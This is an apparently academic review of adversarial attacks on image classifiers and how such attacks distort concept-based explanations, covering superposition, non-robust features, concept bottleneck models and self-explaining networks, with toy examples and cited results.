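| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
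| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The prediction works well when the layer is very narrow. The low clean accuracy in the top row doesn't explain this, because a ResNet-50 with two dimensions classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and still gave a correlation of 0.80. The effect also appears without an added layer. In ordinary vision transformers, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

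In the last column, average overlap falls to a fifth of its original value but the attacks remain almost as damaging, which fits the theory less well. Overlap between class directions therefore seems to determine which other classes an attack disturbs, but something else seems to keep these networks vulnerable when there is little overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

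*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes a stronger claim, that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in a real network, so they measured it indirectly in ResNet18 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The activations of adversarially trained networks were easier to reconstruct this way, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but there may well be one, because adversarial training changes a network in many ways.

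Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network drop fragile features. In an artificial dataset with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 features at two of those levels. However, the dataset makes this result very likely. A weak feature cannot exceed 0.2, while the attacker's total allowance works out to roughly 1, so an attack could easily swamp any weak feature.

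It is therefore still unclear how much real vulnerability comes from superposition. But a concept readout can mix sources even if superposition causes no attacks, because mixing requires only that directions overlap, and in many classifiers some directions have to. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, ResNet-18 computes the scores of 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, so the class directions can't all be at right angles.

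### Three directions in two dimensions

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. Let A, B and C be directions of length 1 at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, 0.87).

Directions 60 degrees apart overlap by 0.5. A and C are 120 degrees apart and overlap by −0.5. Adding A and C gives (0.5, 0.87), which is B.

Suppose feature A stands for "oval", feature B for "sphere" and feature C for a texture that neither lemons nor tomatoes have. A clean lemon activates A, a real sphere activates B, and an attacked lemon activates C as well as A.

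| Input | Active features | Activations | "Oval" readout | "Sphere" readout | "Texture" readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lemon | A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Real sphere | B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attacked lemon | A and C | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this example, the attacked lemon's oval feature is still at full strength, and its sphere feature was never active. But the attacked lemon has the same activations as a real sphere, so every readout is identical. Anyone comparing the clean and attacked lemons would think that "oval" had faded and "sphere" had appeared, the same change that the study of CLIP probes reported for its attacked lemon. Half of the "sphere" readout of 1 comes from the texture and half from the lemon's own oval shape, so true-class evidence contributes to a readout that seems to support the target.

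If the lemon score measures the activations along direction A and the tomato score measures them along direction B, an attacker would choose C because it equals B − A, the best change to the activations. The two scores are tied when the attack has added half of C, and beyond that point the output is "tomato".

Elhage and colleagues describe a general problem in which too many features active together can interfere, so that several different reconstructions fit the same activations.

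### The argument that one layer isn't enough

The example suggests a general argument about concept methods that read a single layer:

1. Such a method computes its results from the activations of that layer and from nothing else about the input.
2. Two inputs can have the same activations in that layer.
3. In one of them, the activations may come entirely from what the image shows, and in the other, partly from an attacker's change.
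4. The method gives the same results for both.
5. So its results can't show how much of a readout is true-class evidence and how much is attack-induced.

Linear probes, concept vectors and matrix factorization use only the activations at a given layer. TCAV's sensitivities also depend only on those activations once the network, the class and the concept vector are fixed. Grounding differs because it also uses the image.

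The attack's features would mix with true-class evidence even without superposition. Suppose all feature directions were at right angles, so that a readout gave the exact strength of its feature. That strength would still be a sum t + s, where t comes from the image and s from the attack, and the sum alone isn't enough to recover either one. Superposition makes the problem harder because the readout may not even show which features are active.

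Two real images can have nearly the same activations. Zini and colleagues' attack on vision-language models produces this kind of close match. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes another such attack, by Sabour and colleagues, that gives one image nearly the same activations as a second image in any hidden layer the attacker chooses. When Sabour and colleagues turned those activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the second image. A concept method that read this layer would probably describe the second image too.

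Ordinary targeted attacks can have a similar effect near the output. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two convolutional networks until images of the same class had almost the same activations in the second-to-last layer. Targeted attacks on these networks moved an image's activations almost exactly to the average for the target class.

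Reading one layer can't guarantee that the attack's features will be separated from true-class evidence, and separating them becomes harder as an attack brings the activations closer to those of real images. But if the activations differ at all, some method could in principle detect the difference, so the argument doesn't show that separation fails for every attack.

### Reading other layers

Reading earlier layers as well can help distinguish the attacked lemon from the real sphere, because they are different images and must differ somewhere below the chosen layer. Later layers can't help if the activations at the chosen layer are identical, since the network computes all later activations from them.

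Su and colleagues found evidence that early layers keep information about the true class. At each layer, they assigned an attacked image to the class whose average activations were closest to the image's own. In early layers this method still had significant accuracy, even though attacks can reduce the whole network's accuracy to zero. This fits Mikriukov and colleagues' finding that the change an attack causes inside the network grows with depth.

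This objection works against the claim that the whole network has lost the true class. It helps less with concept readouts, because the early layers that the attack disturbs least are often the ones where "oval" and "sphere" are hardest to read. Su and colleagues also used attacks that target only the output. An attacker who knew which early layer a defender reads could include that layer in the search for a perturbation, as the attack by Sabour and colleagues does with its chosen layer.

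### Unnatural combinations of features

Another reply is that attacks can be detected because they activate features that never occur together in real images. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in their sparse autoencoders on 100,000 clean images and the same number of attacked ones. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, while images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351, or 2.8 times as many.

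The size of the increase depends on the attack. A weaker, one-step attack raised the count only from 126 to 128. The large increase may also originate in the dictionary rather than in what the network represents, because a dictionary learned from ordinary activations may need many features to describe unfamiliar ones.

An unusual feature count may reveal that something is wrong with the image, but it doesn't show whether the "sphere" readout comes from the image or from the attack, which a concept method is supposed to show. In the three-direction example, the count wouldn't even reveal that something is wrong. The attacked lemon has two active features and the real sphere has one, but their activations are the same, so any method that counts features from the activations gives the same count for both.

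### Nonlinear and sparse readouts

The interference formula applies to linear readouts. A nonlinear readout can filter out small overlaps, for example by ignoring values below a threshold, but it can't separate identical activations, because any function gives the same output for the same input.

Sparse readouts look for the smallest set of features that explains the activations. For the attacked lemon, B alone explains them with fewer features than A and C together, so a sparse readout would wrongly report a sphere.

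A preference for few features is more useful in larger layers. Two combinations of features give the same activations only if their difference is zero. This takes just three features in the example, since B − A − C = 0, but may take hundreds in a layer with hundreds of dimensions. In that case, two combinations of a few features each can't coincide exactly. This idea comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. But an attacker can activate many features a little, and a practical readout has to tolerate small errors, so a near match is enough to mislead it. Gorton and Lewis note that the usual guarantees cover random combinations of features but not adversarial ones.

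Stevinson and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder removes an attack. In a CLIP model with 768 dimensions per layer, they replaced the original activations with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with a dictionary of 49,152 features, then let the network continue. For clean images that the network had classified correctly, accuracy stayed at 99% in three of the four layers tested and fell to 86% in the last. For adversarial images that the network had misclassified, accuracy rose from zero to only 1 or 2% in the same three layers and to 11% in the last. The sparse features therefore preserved most of what made the attack work, which is useful for studying attacks, but sparsity alone did not filter out the attack.

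Attackers can also target the sparse concepts directly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three language models by changing a single token, a word or part of a word, in a short text. In the results they highlight, one changed token could nearly double the overlap between a text's active concepts and those of an unrelated text. When the aim was only to change the concepts, 20 to 30% of the original ones remained among the most active. Attacks on individual concepts switched more than 60% of those selected, and about 90% when the goal was to turn a concept off.

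The attacks hardly changed the results of linear probes on the language models' own activations. Each probe detected one broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive, and the share of cases it missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks manipulate the sparse concepts without substantially altering the model's internal representations.

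The probes support only part of this conclusion. The output of a probe for "harmful" can stay the same while hundreds of more specific features change, and the autoencoder may be capturing some of those changes correctly. Replacing one word with a synonym, without any attack, reduced the overlap of active concepts by about 30%, although it never switched any of the individual concepts that Li and colleagues had selected. A change in an attacked image's sparse concepts could therefore come from the network's activations or from the autoencoder's sensitivity to small differences in them.

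## Whether attack-induced features are evidence for the target class

An attack that changes a network's output from "lemon" to "tomato" may also raise the "sphere" or "red" readout. Whether these readouts are evidence for "tomato" depends on what one means by evidence:

- Model evidence is whatever raises the model's score for the class.
- Predictive evidence is whatever occurs more often in ordinary images of the class than in other images.
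- Visible evidence is whatever a person can see in the image and would take as a sign of the class.

If "red" raises the tomato score, an explanation that cites it for an attacked photograph of a lemon is right about the model evidence but wrong about the visible evidence, because the fruit still looks yellow. This is also why an object detector usually failed to find wrong-class attributes in attacked images. The dispute is about predictive evidence. The attacker's change looks like noise, but it may contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of tomatoes, too faintly for people to notice.

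### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks often work by adding such patterns. By a feature they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is broader than a direction in a network's activations. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

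average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, so that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has chosen the worst allowed change d for each image:

average of min y · f(x + d) ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Suppose tomatoes are labeled +1 and lemons −1, and a shape feature agrees with the label by 0.8 on average. If an attack can lower this by only 0.1, the feature is robust. A faint texture might agree by 0.3, but if an attack can lower that by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the texture points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so nothing in it discourages the network from using the texture.

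*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images and describes these features as noise-like when isolated.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether attacks add predictive features in five steps:

1. They trained a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. They chose a target class for each training image and attacked the image until the network output that class.
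3. They labelled the attacked image with the target class, so that an image of a cat might have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on clean images with correct labels.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the attacker's change was equivalent to about 2 brightness steps out of 255 if spread evenly. The second collection consisted of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

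| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned only those quirks, which would not help it classify clean images.

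The harder test uses fixed targets, so every cat is labeled "deer", every deer is labeled "dog", and so on. A network that learned from what the pictures show would call clean cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the attacks on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. In that case the new network learned mostly from the visible objects.

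These accuracies reflect the training images as a group. A network can learn from 50,000 attacked images even if many of them contain no predictive features, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular attacked image contains them.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) identified a further problem with random targets. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1 toward the target. Images randomly labelled "cat" will then have a value of 1.1 if they show cats and −0.9 if they show dogs, for an average of 0.1. Images labelled "dog" will average −0.1. The new network could learn from this small difference, even though the feature is robust. Using only robust features, Goh reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets but 6.8% with fixed ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the matching CIFAR-10 result in the table is 63.3%, so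 leakage may account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests.

### Attacks without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed targeted attacks that fail this test. An ordinary attack from "dog" to "plane" might make the image slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such features, Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starts and searched for a change that minimizes

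J(x + d, t) + average of Jᵢ(x + d, y).

The first term is the attacked network's loss for the target class, and the second is the other networks' average loss for the true class. The attack therefore has to fool one network while the others still predict the true class.

The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10, where each pixel could change by up to 8 out of 255. Transfer means that a newly trained network also outputs the target class. The last two columns show the results of repeating the training experiment with fixed targets.

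| Attack | Success | Transfer | Correct class learned | Shifted class learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's attack succeeds almost as often, but a new network trained on its examples learns nothing useful about the target classes. An attack-induced feature can therefore count as evidence for the target class within the attacked model without helping to predict that class in real data.

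Nakkiran also devised a task in which, on any reasonable definition, the data have no fragile features to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule classifies the images robustly. But when a network had been trained until it memorized the wrong labels, a change of 0.01, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), was enough to change its output on almost every test image. Overfitting can't fully explain vulnerability, though, because *Feature Purification* (2020) shows that, in its theoretical setting, ordinary training leaves certain networks with almost no robustness even with unlimited data.

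In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accept that some attacks exploit bugs. They say they meant to claim only that useful fragile features exist and cause part of the problem. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for a link between transfer and useful features, since models learn nothing from the attacks that don't transfer.

Engstrom and colleagues' argument that ordinary attacks do more than leak a few useful features is weaker than their others. They cite the network that learned the correct classes better than the shifted ones (43.7% against 16.2%), but the order is reversed for the ordinary attack in Nakkiran's table (23.7% against 40.4%). Fragile features were still learnable in that case, but the new network relied more on the visible objects.

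Another respondent, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network learns by distillation, meaning that it copies what the first network does. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They add that copying features is their own hypothesis, and that copying useless features wouldn't produce good accuracy on clean images. This reply seems right, and it clarifies that the experiment measures whether features the attacked network relies on predict the class in ordinary images.

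### What the attacker's change contains

Later theory describes these features more exactly, at least for simple networks. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. The best attack on its decision boundary toward target t, which is +1 or −1, is

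d = ε · t · v / ‖v‖, where v = Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ.

Here xₖ are the training images, yₖ their labels and λₖ positive weights. If tomatoes are +1 and lemons −1, an attack toward "tomato" adds a faint copy of every training tomato and subtracts a faint copy of every training lemon. A new network trained on attacked images has a decision rule with two parts, one from the mislabelled pictures and one proportional to the original network's rule. If the targets are random, the part from the mislabelled pictures largely cancels out as the number of images grows.

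This supports the claim that perturbations are predictive, but not the claim that people can't perceive the predictive part. A faint sum of tomato images would contain some redness and roundness, so "red" would fairly describe part of it. Kumano and colleagues leave open whether the features in a perturbation are robust. Their main theorem also covers random targets, where leakage is possible, and they need a further assumption to handle flipped labels.

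In their experiments, networks could learn from the perturbations even without pictures. New networks trained on random noise with added perturbations classified real images of handwritten digits with 28 to 33% accuracy and clothing with 26 to 30%, but reached only about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs in which the attack had changed only a few pixels reached 54.9% with random targets and 16.8% with fixed ones.

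A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the requirement that images be nearly at right angles, but assumes a very wide network. It proves that a network trained on clean images and one trained on attacked images agree about an input under three conditions. Two require the input to be far enough from the decision boundaries. The third requires the main terms of the two networks' rules to already agree about the input, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in general.

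### How many attacks use predictive features

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both kinds of experiment on CIFAR-10. Ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, while attacks built by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. They then tried to sort individual attacked images by training four more networks of the same design from different random starts. If F(x) is the average of these networks' output probabilities, their measure is

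JS(F(x), F(x + d)) / typical JS between clean images of classes y and t,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the attack exploited a bug in one network.

The table gives the share of successful targeted attacks with a value below 0.1. A dash means Crawford and colleagues don't report that combination.

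| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% |

On a standard network, the smallest successful attacks mostly exploit bugs, but successful attacks at the common budget of 8 almost never do. This matters for the concept experiments, which used different budgets. The smallest budget in the bird, animal and object experiments was 0.01, or about 2.6 out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In Crawford and colleagues' network, bugs accounted for 40% or more of successful attacks of about that size, although this share could be quite different for other networks and larger images.

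A second check used stronger attacks, with a budget of 16. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary attacked images were still classified as the target class, while 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method were classified as the true class again. The ordinary attacks evidently added something more stable than an effect limited to one exact input.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it records how much the other networks' outputs changed, not whether they moved toward the target, so an image that those networks assign to a third class can also score high. (Nakkiran's transfer figures do count only images assigned to the target class.) Second, networks may share bugs. If vulnerability comes from superposition, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, one attack could fool several networks without adding anything that predicts the target class. A high value is therefore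 suggestive, but training a new network on the attacked images is a more direct test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, set a higher standard for usefulness by testing whether features help across several training methods. They built CIFAR-10 training sets meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features, then trained models on each set with ordinary training and with three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They trained a linear classifier on what each method had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

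This result is a good reason to doubt that these features capture anything essential about tomatoes, and it limits how useful they are. But it doesn't show that they fail to predict the class, because a pattern can be more common in photographs of tomatoes than in other photographs even if a method that is never given the word "tomato" might not learn it.

A predictive feature can also indicate the wrong class for a given image. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), non-robust features mislead standard networks on some clean test images that robust networks classify correctly. The attacker causes the same kind of error deliberately, by taking a photograph with no tomatoes and adding a pattern that usually appears with them.

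### Naming a concept the image lacks

The attacked lemon is plainly not red. Suppose, though, that ordinary photographs of tomatoes contain a faint pattern P. Many of the red examples used to train a "red" probe may be tomatoes, so the probe may learn to respond partly to P. If the attack adds P to the lemon, the probe's readout rises. The concept method has then detected a pattern that does predict tomatoes, but has mislabeled it as "red". A better description would be "a faint pattern that often accompanies tomatoes".

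If the attack instead exploits a bug, ordinary photographs contain no such pattern. The rise in "red" is then an artefact that is not evidence about tomatoes and would probably disappear in a network trained from another random start. It may still be model evidence, because this network may use that direction to compute the tomato score.

The training experiments don't show which description fits a given readout, because they test whether the attacker's change predicts the class, not whether it predicts the concept. A pattern might predict tomatoes without predicting redness, and a red fire truck would then lack it. In one test, a classifier trained on attacked "bird" regions located real birds. That comes closer to testing the concept, but the original bird classifier had selected those regions.

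A feature can predict a class well on clean images and still not be evidence for that class when an attack raises it. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh describes a feature that is the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless one. A "red" readout could work this way, with real redness raising the first part and the attack raising the second. The readout would predict tomatoes on ordinary photographs, even though the part raised by the attack has no predictive value. Engstrom and colleagues note that such features can't explain why training a new network succeeds with fixed targets, because the useful part would teach it the wrong classes, but they could still explain a particular concept readout.

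Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. This holds if a meaningful explanation has to cite evidence people can see. By a looser standard, the explanation "a faint pattern that often accompanies tomatoes" is meaningful, and a reader would at least know not to look for red in the photograph.

### Naming a concept both classes share

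When an attack changes a classifier's prediction from "lemon" to "banana", the explanation might cite "yellow". Yellow can raise the banana score, is more common in photographs of bananas than in most other photographs, and is visible in the image. It is therefore evidence for "banana" in all three senses, whether the attack used predictive features or a bug.

Even if the readout for "yellow" is 0.9 both before and after the attack, its source may have changed. After the attack, all of it could still come from the lemon's colour, or 0.6 could come from the colour and the other 0.3 from a pattern that often accompanies bananas or from a bug. Grounding wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the name "yellow" fits the image in all of them.

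The yellow feature also doesn't explain why the output changed. If it counts equally toward banana and lemon, it contributes nothing to banana's lead, however high its readout.

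## When a changed class must change the concepts, and when it need not

In a strict concept bottleneck model, an attack can't change the class without changing at least one of the concept readouts g(x). How far the readouts have to move depends on the final mapping from concepts to class.

### The smallest change in the concepts

Suppose the last step is linear, so that the score of class c is

S(c) = w(c) · g(x) + b(c),

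where w(c) contains the weights and b(c) is a constant. On the clean image, the true class y leads the target t by a margin m = S(y) − S(t). If an attack changes the readouts by r, the target gains

(w(t) − w(y)) · r

on the true class, and it needs a gain of m to draw level. For a given length of r, the gain is largest when r points in the same direction as w(t) − w(y), and it then equals the product of the two lengths. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has length

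m / ‖w(t) − w(y)‖.

In the lemon and tomato model, lemon scores 2.4 higher than tomato on the clean photograph. The tomato weights minus the lemon weights are (−2, 2, −1, 1), which has length √10, or about 3.16. The smallest shift that closes this gap is 2.4 / 3.16, or about 0.76. It moves the readouts for oval, sphere, yellow and red from (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) to (0.42, 0.58, 0.66, 0.34), where both classes score 1.5. Any further shift in the same direction changes the output to "tomato".

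An explanation at this point doesn't clearly favour either class. Sphere and red contribute 1.16 and 0.34 to tomato, while oval and yellow contribute 0.84 and 0.66 to lemon. A tool that lists only concepts with readouts above 0.5 would show "sphere" and "yellow", one from each fruit. The attack in the original example moved the readouts by 1.05, so it left clearer evidence for tomato. An attacker who looks for the smallest change to the pixels will probably stop near the tie, though that change needn't produce the smallest change in the concepts.

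With more than two classes, the formula gives only a lower limit, because a third class may overtake both. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, applied it to a bottleneck model that recognizes 15 bird species from 312 attributes. The smallest shift averaged 0.46, which is 0.026 per attribute on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly. So the concepts have to change, but a user who compares the two lists might not notice. Sridhar calculated these shifts from the weights of the last layer, so the results don't show that altering a photograph could produce them.

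### Readouts that change without crossing the cut-off

Many tools report each concept only as present or absent. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, tested whether an untargeted attack on a strict bottleneck model could change the class without moving any concept across the 0.5 cut-off between absent and present. They used bird photographs and artificial pictures of two shapes, where the class is the pair of shapes and the concepts are properties such as colour, size and stripes. The table compares this attack's success rate with that of an ordinary attack, which ignores the concepts.

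| Images | Concepts | Attack that avoids the cut-offs | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 112 | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| Shapes, 10 classes | 5 | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| Shapes, 21 classes | 9 | 26.6% | 22.5% |

These results are compatible with the argument about strict bottlenecks, because the exact readouts did change. Such an attack would fail on the lemon model as it stands, because lemon scores more than 1.5 and tomato less than 1.5 whenever oval and yellow are above 0.5 and sphere and red are below it. But if a constant 0.5 were added to the tomato score, readouts of (0.55, 0.45, 0.55, 0.45) would give lemon 1.65 and tomato 1.85, and the tool would list "oval" and "yellow" next to the output "tomato".

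The bird result is less informative than it looks, because the model had not learned the bird concepts well. It got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half of the images, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as guessing. The models did learn the concepts for the shapes, but none of those concepts names a shape, so training a model to identify the shapes can lead it to pass information about them through the exact values of the readouts. This would be leakage, and it would make the class sensitive to changes in those values that don't show up in the yes-or-no answers.

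One remedy is to round every readout to 0 or 1 before computing the class. An attack then can't change the class unless at least one concept crosses the cut-off. In the lemon model, at least two must cross, because the smallest change that makes the output "tomato" is losing "oval" and gaining "sphere". When Opsahl and Antun tried rounding on the birds, the bottleneck model became substantially less accurate, another sign that it had relied on the exact values.

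### A second path to the class

Some models compute the class from the concepts and from additional information that bypasses them:

y = f(g(x), s(x)).

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) calls these sidechannel models and explains that developers add s(x) because the concepts alone limit accuracy. Opsahl and Antun's hybrid models belong to this group and were generally the most accurate in the study, especially with few training images.

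In such a model, an attack can change the class through s(x) alone. Suppose the lemon model had a second path that added 2.5 to the tomato score on the attacked image. If the concept readouts stayed at their clean values, lemon would score 2.7 and tomato 2.8. The concepts would correctly describe a yellow oval, but the output would be "tomato". A faithful explanation of the output would have to include the 2.5 points from the second path, which the model has no concept name for.

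Opsahl and Antun's experiments without attacks suggest that hybrid models can predict the class mostly through the second path. The hybrid models did no worse than an ordinary network on generated pictures whose concepts carried no information about the class, and rounding the concepts hardly affected them on the bird pictures. But Opsahl and Antun attacked only the strict bottleneck models, so it is unknown how often an attack on a hybrid model changes the class and leaves the concepts alone. An attacker who aims only at the class will probably disturb both.

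Concept embedding models have a less obvious second path, because they compute the class from the concepts' vectors. As *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) points out, the individual numbers in these vectors have no clear meaning, so the concept names can't explain the class. The reported probability of "striped" could stay at 0.9 while its vector shifted enough to change the output. The blurring test by Saralajew and colleagues showed a similar mismatch between the reported concepts and the output without an attacker.

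### Changed concepts and an unchanged class

An attack can also change the concepts without changing the class, even in a strict bottleneck, because many different lists of concepts lead to the same class. The lemon model outputs whichever class scores higher. If an attack swapped the readouts for yellow and red, giving (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9), lemon would still score higher, 1.9 to 1.1, so the output would be correct even though the concepts described a red oval.

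Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attacked concept bottleneck models in this way in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*. In one experiment, using handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays, they picked a concept that the model had marked as present and tried to erase it without changing the class. For the X-rays, whose concepts are medical measurements, they counted a change of more than 2 in the value as an erasure. The table shows the share of concepts erased.

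| Images | Concepts and class trained together | Concepts trained first | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 67% | 44% | 18% |
| Birds | 66% | 56% | 23% |
| Knee X-rays | 62% | 54% | 1% |

Sinha and colleagues suggest that concepts learned together with the class are easier to attack, because they are more likely to pick up chance correlations with it.

A second kind of attack added concepts without changing the model's output. On birds, it introduced about a third as many concepts as the model had originally reported, while 92% of the original ones remained. On digits, the new concepts outnumbered the original ones (114%). Ten of the twelve digit concepts name a digit, such as "is a 4", and the other two are for curved and straight lines. The attack could add at most one of the line concepts, so the model must typically have reported the name of a different digit as well, which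 is evidence for a wrong class.

A third attack removed and added concepts at once. On birds, 20% of the concepts listed before or after the attack appeared in both lists, compared with 51% for an attack that gave no weight to the concepts.

The attacks on birds could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, about six times the common limit of 8 out of 255. The jointly trained bird model also got 13% of its concepts wrong before any attack, compared with the 3.1% that Koh and colleagues reported for theirs, so it may have been unusually vulnerable.

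The robust training in the last column is adversarial training aimed at the concepts. It also made the model less accurate than joint training did, raising the share of misclassified birds from 19% to 28% and the share of wrong concepts from 13% to 18%.

### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining network computes a class score as a sum of concepts, each multiplied by an influence score:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x).

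Here hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its influence. The network learns both from the image. Its design requires the influence scores to be stable when the concepts are, but it doesn't limit how quickly the concepts can change with the image. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this to alter a handwritten 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2 while the output remained "9".

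An attack could also change the class through the influence scores, since the network calculates them from the image. The scores hardly changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected them to respond as if the image really were a 2. Across the test images, an attacked digit's concepts were generally closer to those of some different digit than a clean digit's concepts were to those of its nearest match of the same digit. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a common limit for handwritten digits but plainly visible in most photographs.

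Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network that compares each image with 15 learned prototypes, typical examples of digits, and computes the class from the distances using fixed weights. This network has no second path. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. Afterwards, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the nearest 2 was at 1.12. The network still output "2", so a user would see a correct classification with an explanation that the image most resembles a 0.

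*Birds look like cars* (2025) argues that concept bottleneck models are safer than prototype networks in one respect, because their stricter training prevents anyone from fooling them with manipulated prototypes. But the bird experiments show that an altered image can still change a concept's readout, even when labels fix what the concept should mean.

### How much a fixed class restrains the concepts

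If a class depends only on the concepts, keeping the class fixed should limit how far an attacker can change them. Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*. Zero-shot models recognize classes that were absent from their training data. Like the attribute-based classifier of Gulshad and colleagues, they choose the class whose list of concepts matches best, so the class depends only on the concepts.

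Peng and colleagues attacked the concepts once while letting the class change and once while holding it fixed. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted concepts, multiplied by 100, for the unseen classes in one of their three models.

| Images | Clean | Class free to change | Class held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1.60 | 4.41 | 2.21 |
| Birds | 0.36 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| Scenes | 1.09 | 3.74 | 1.45 |

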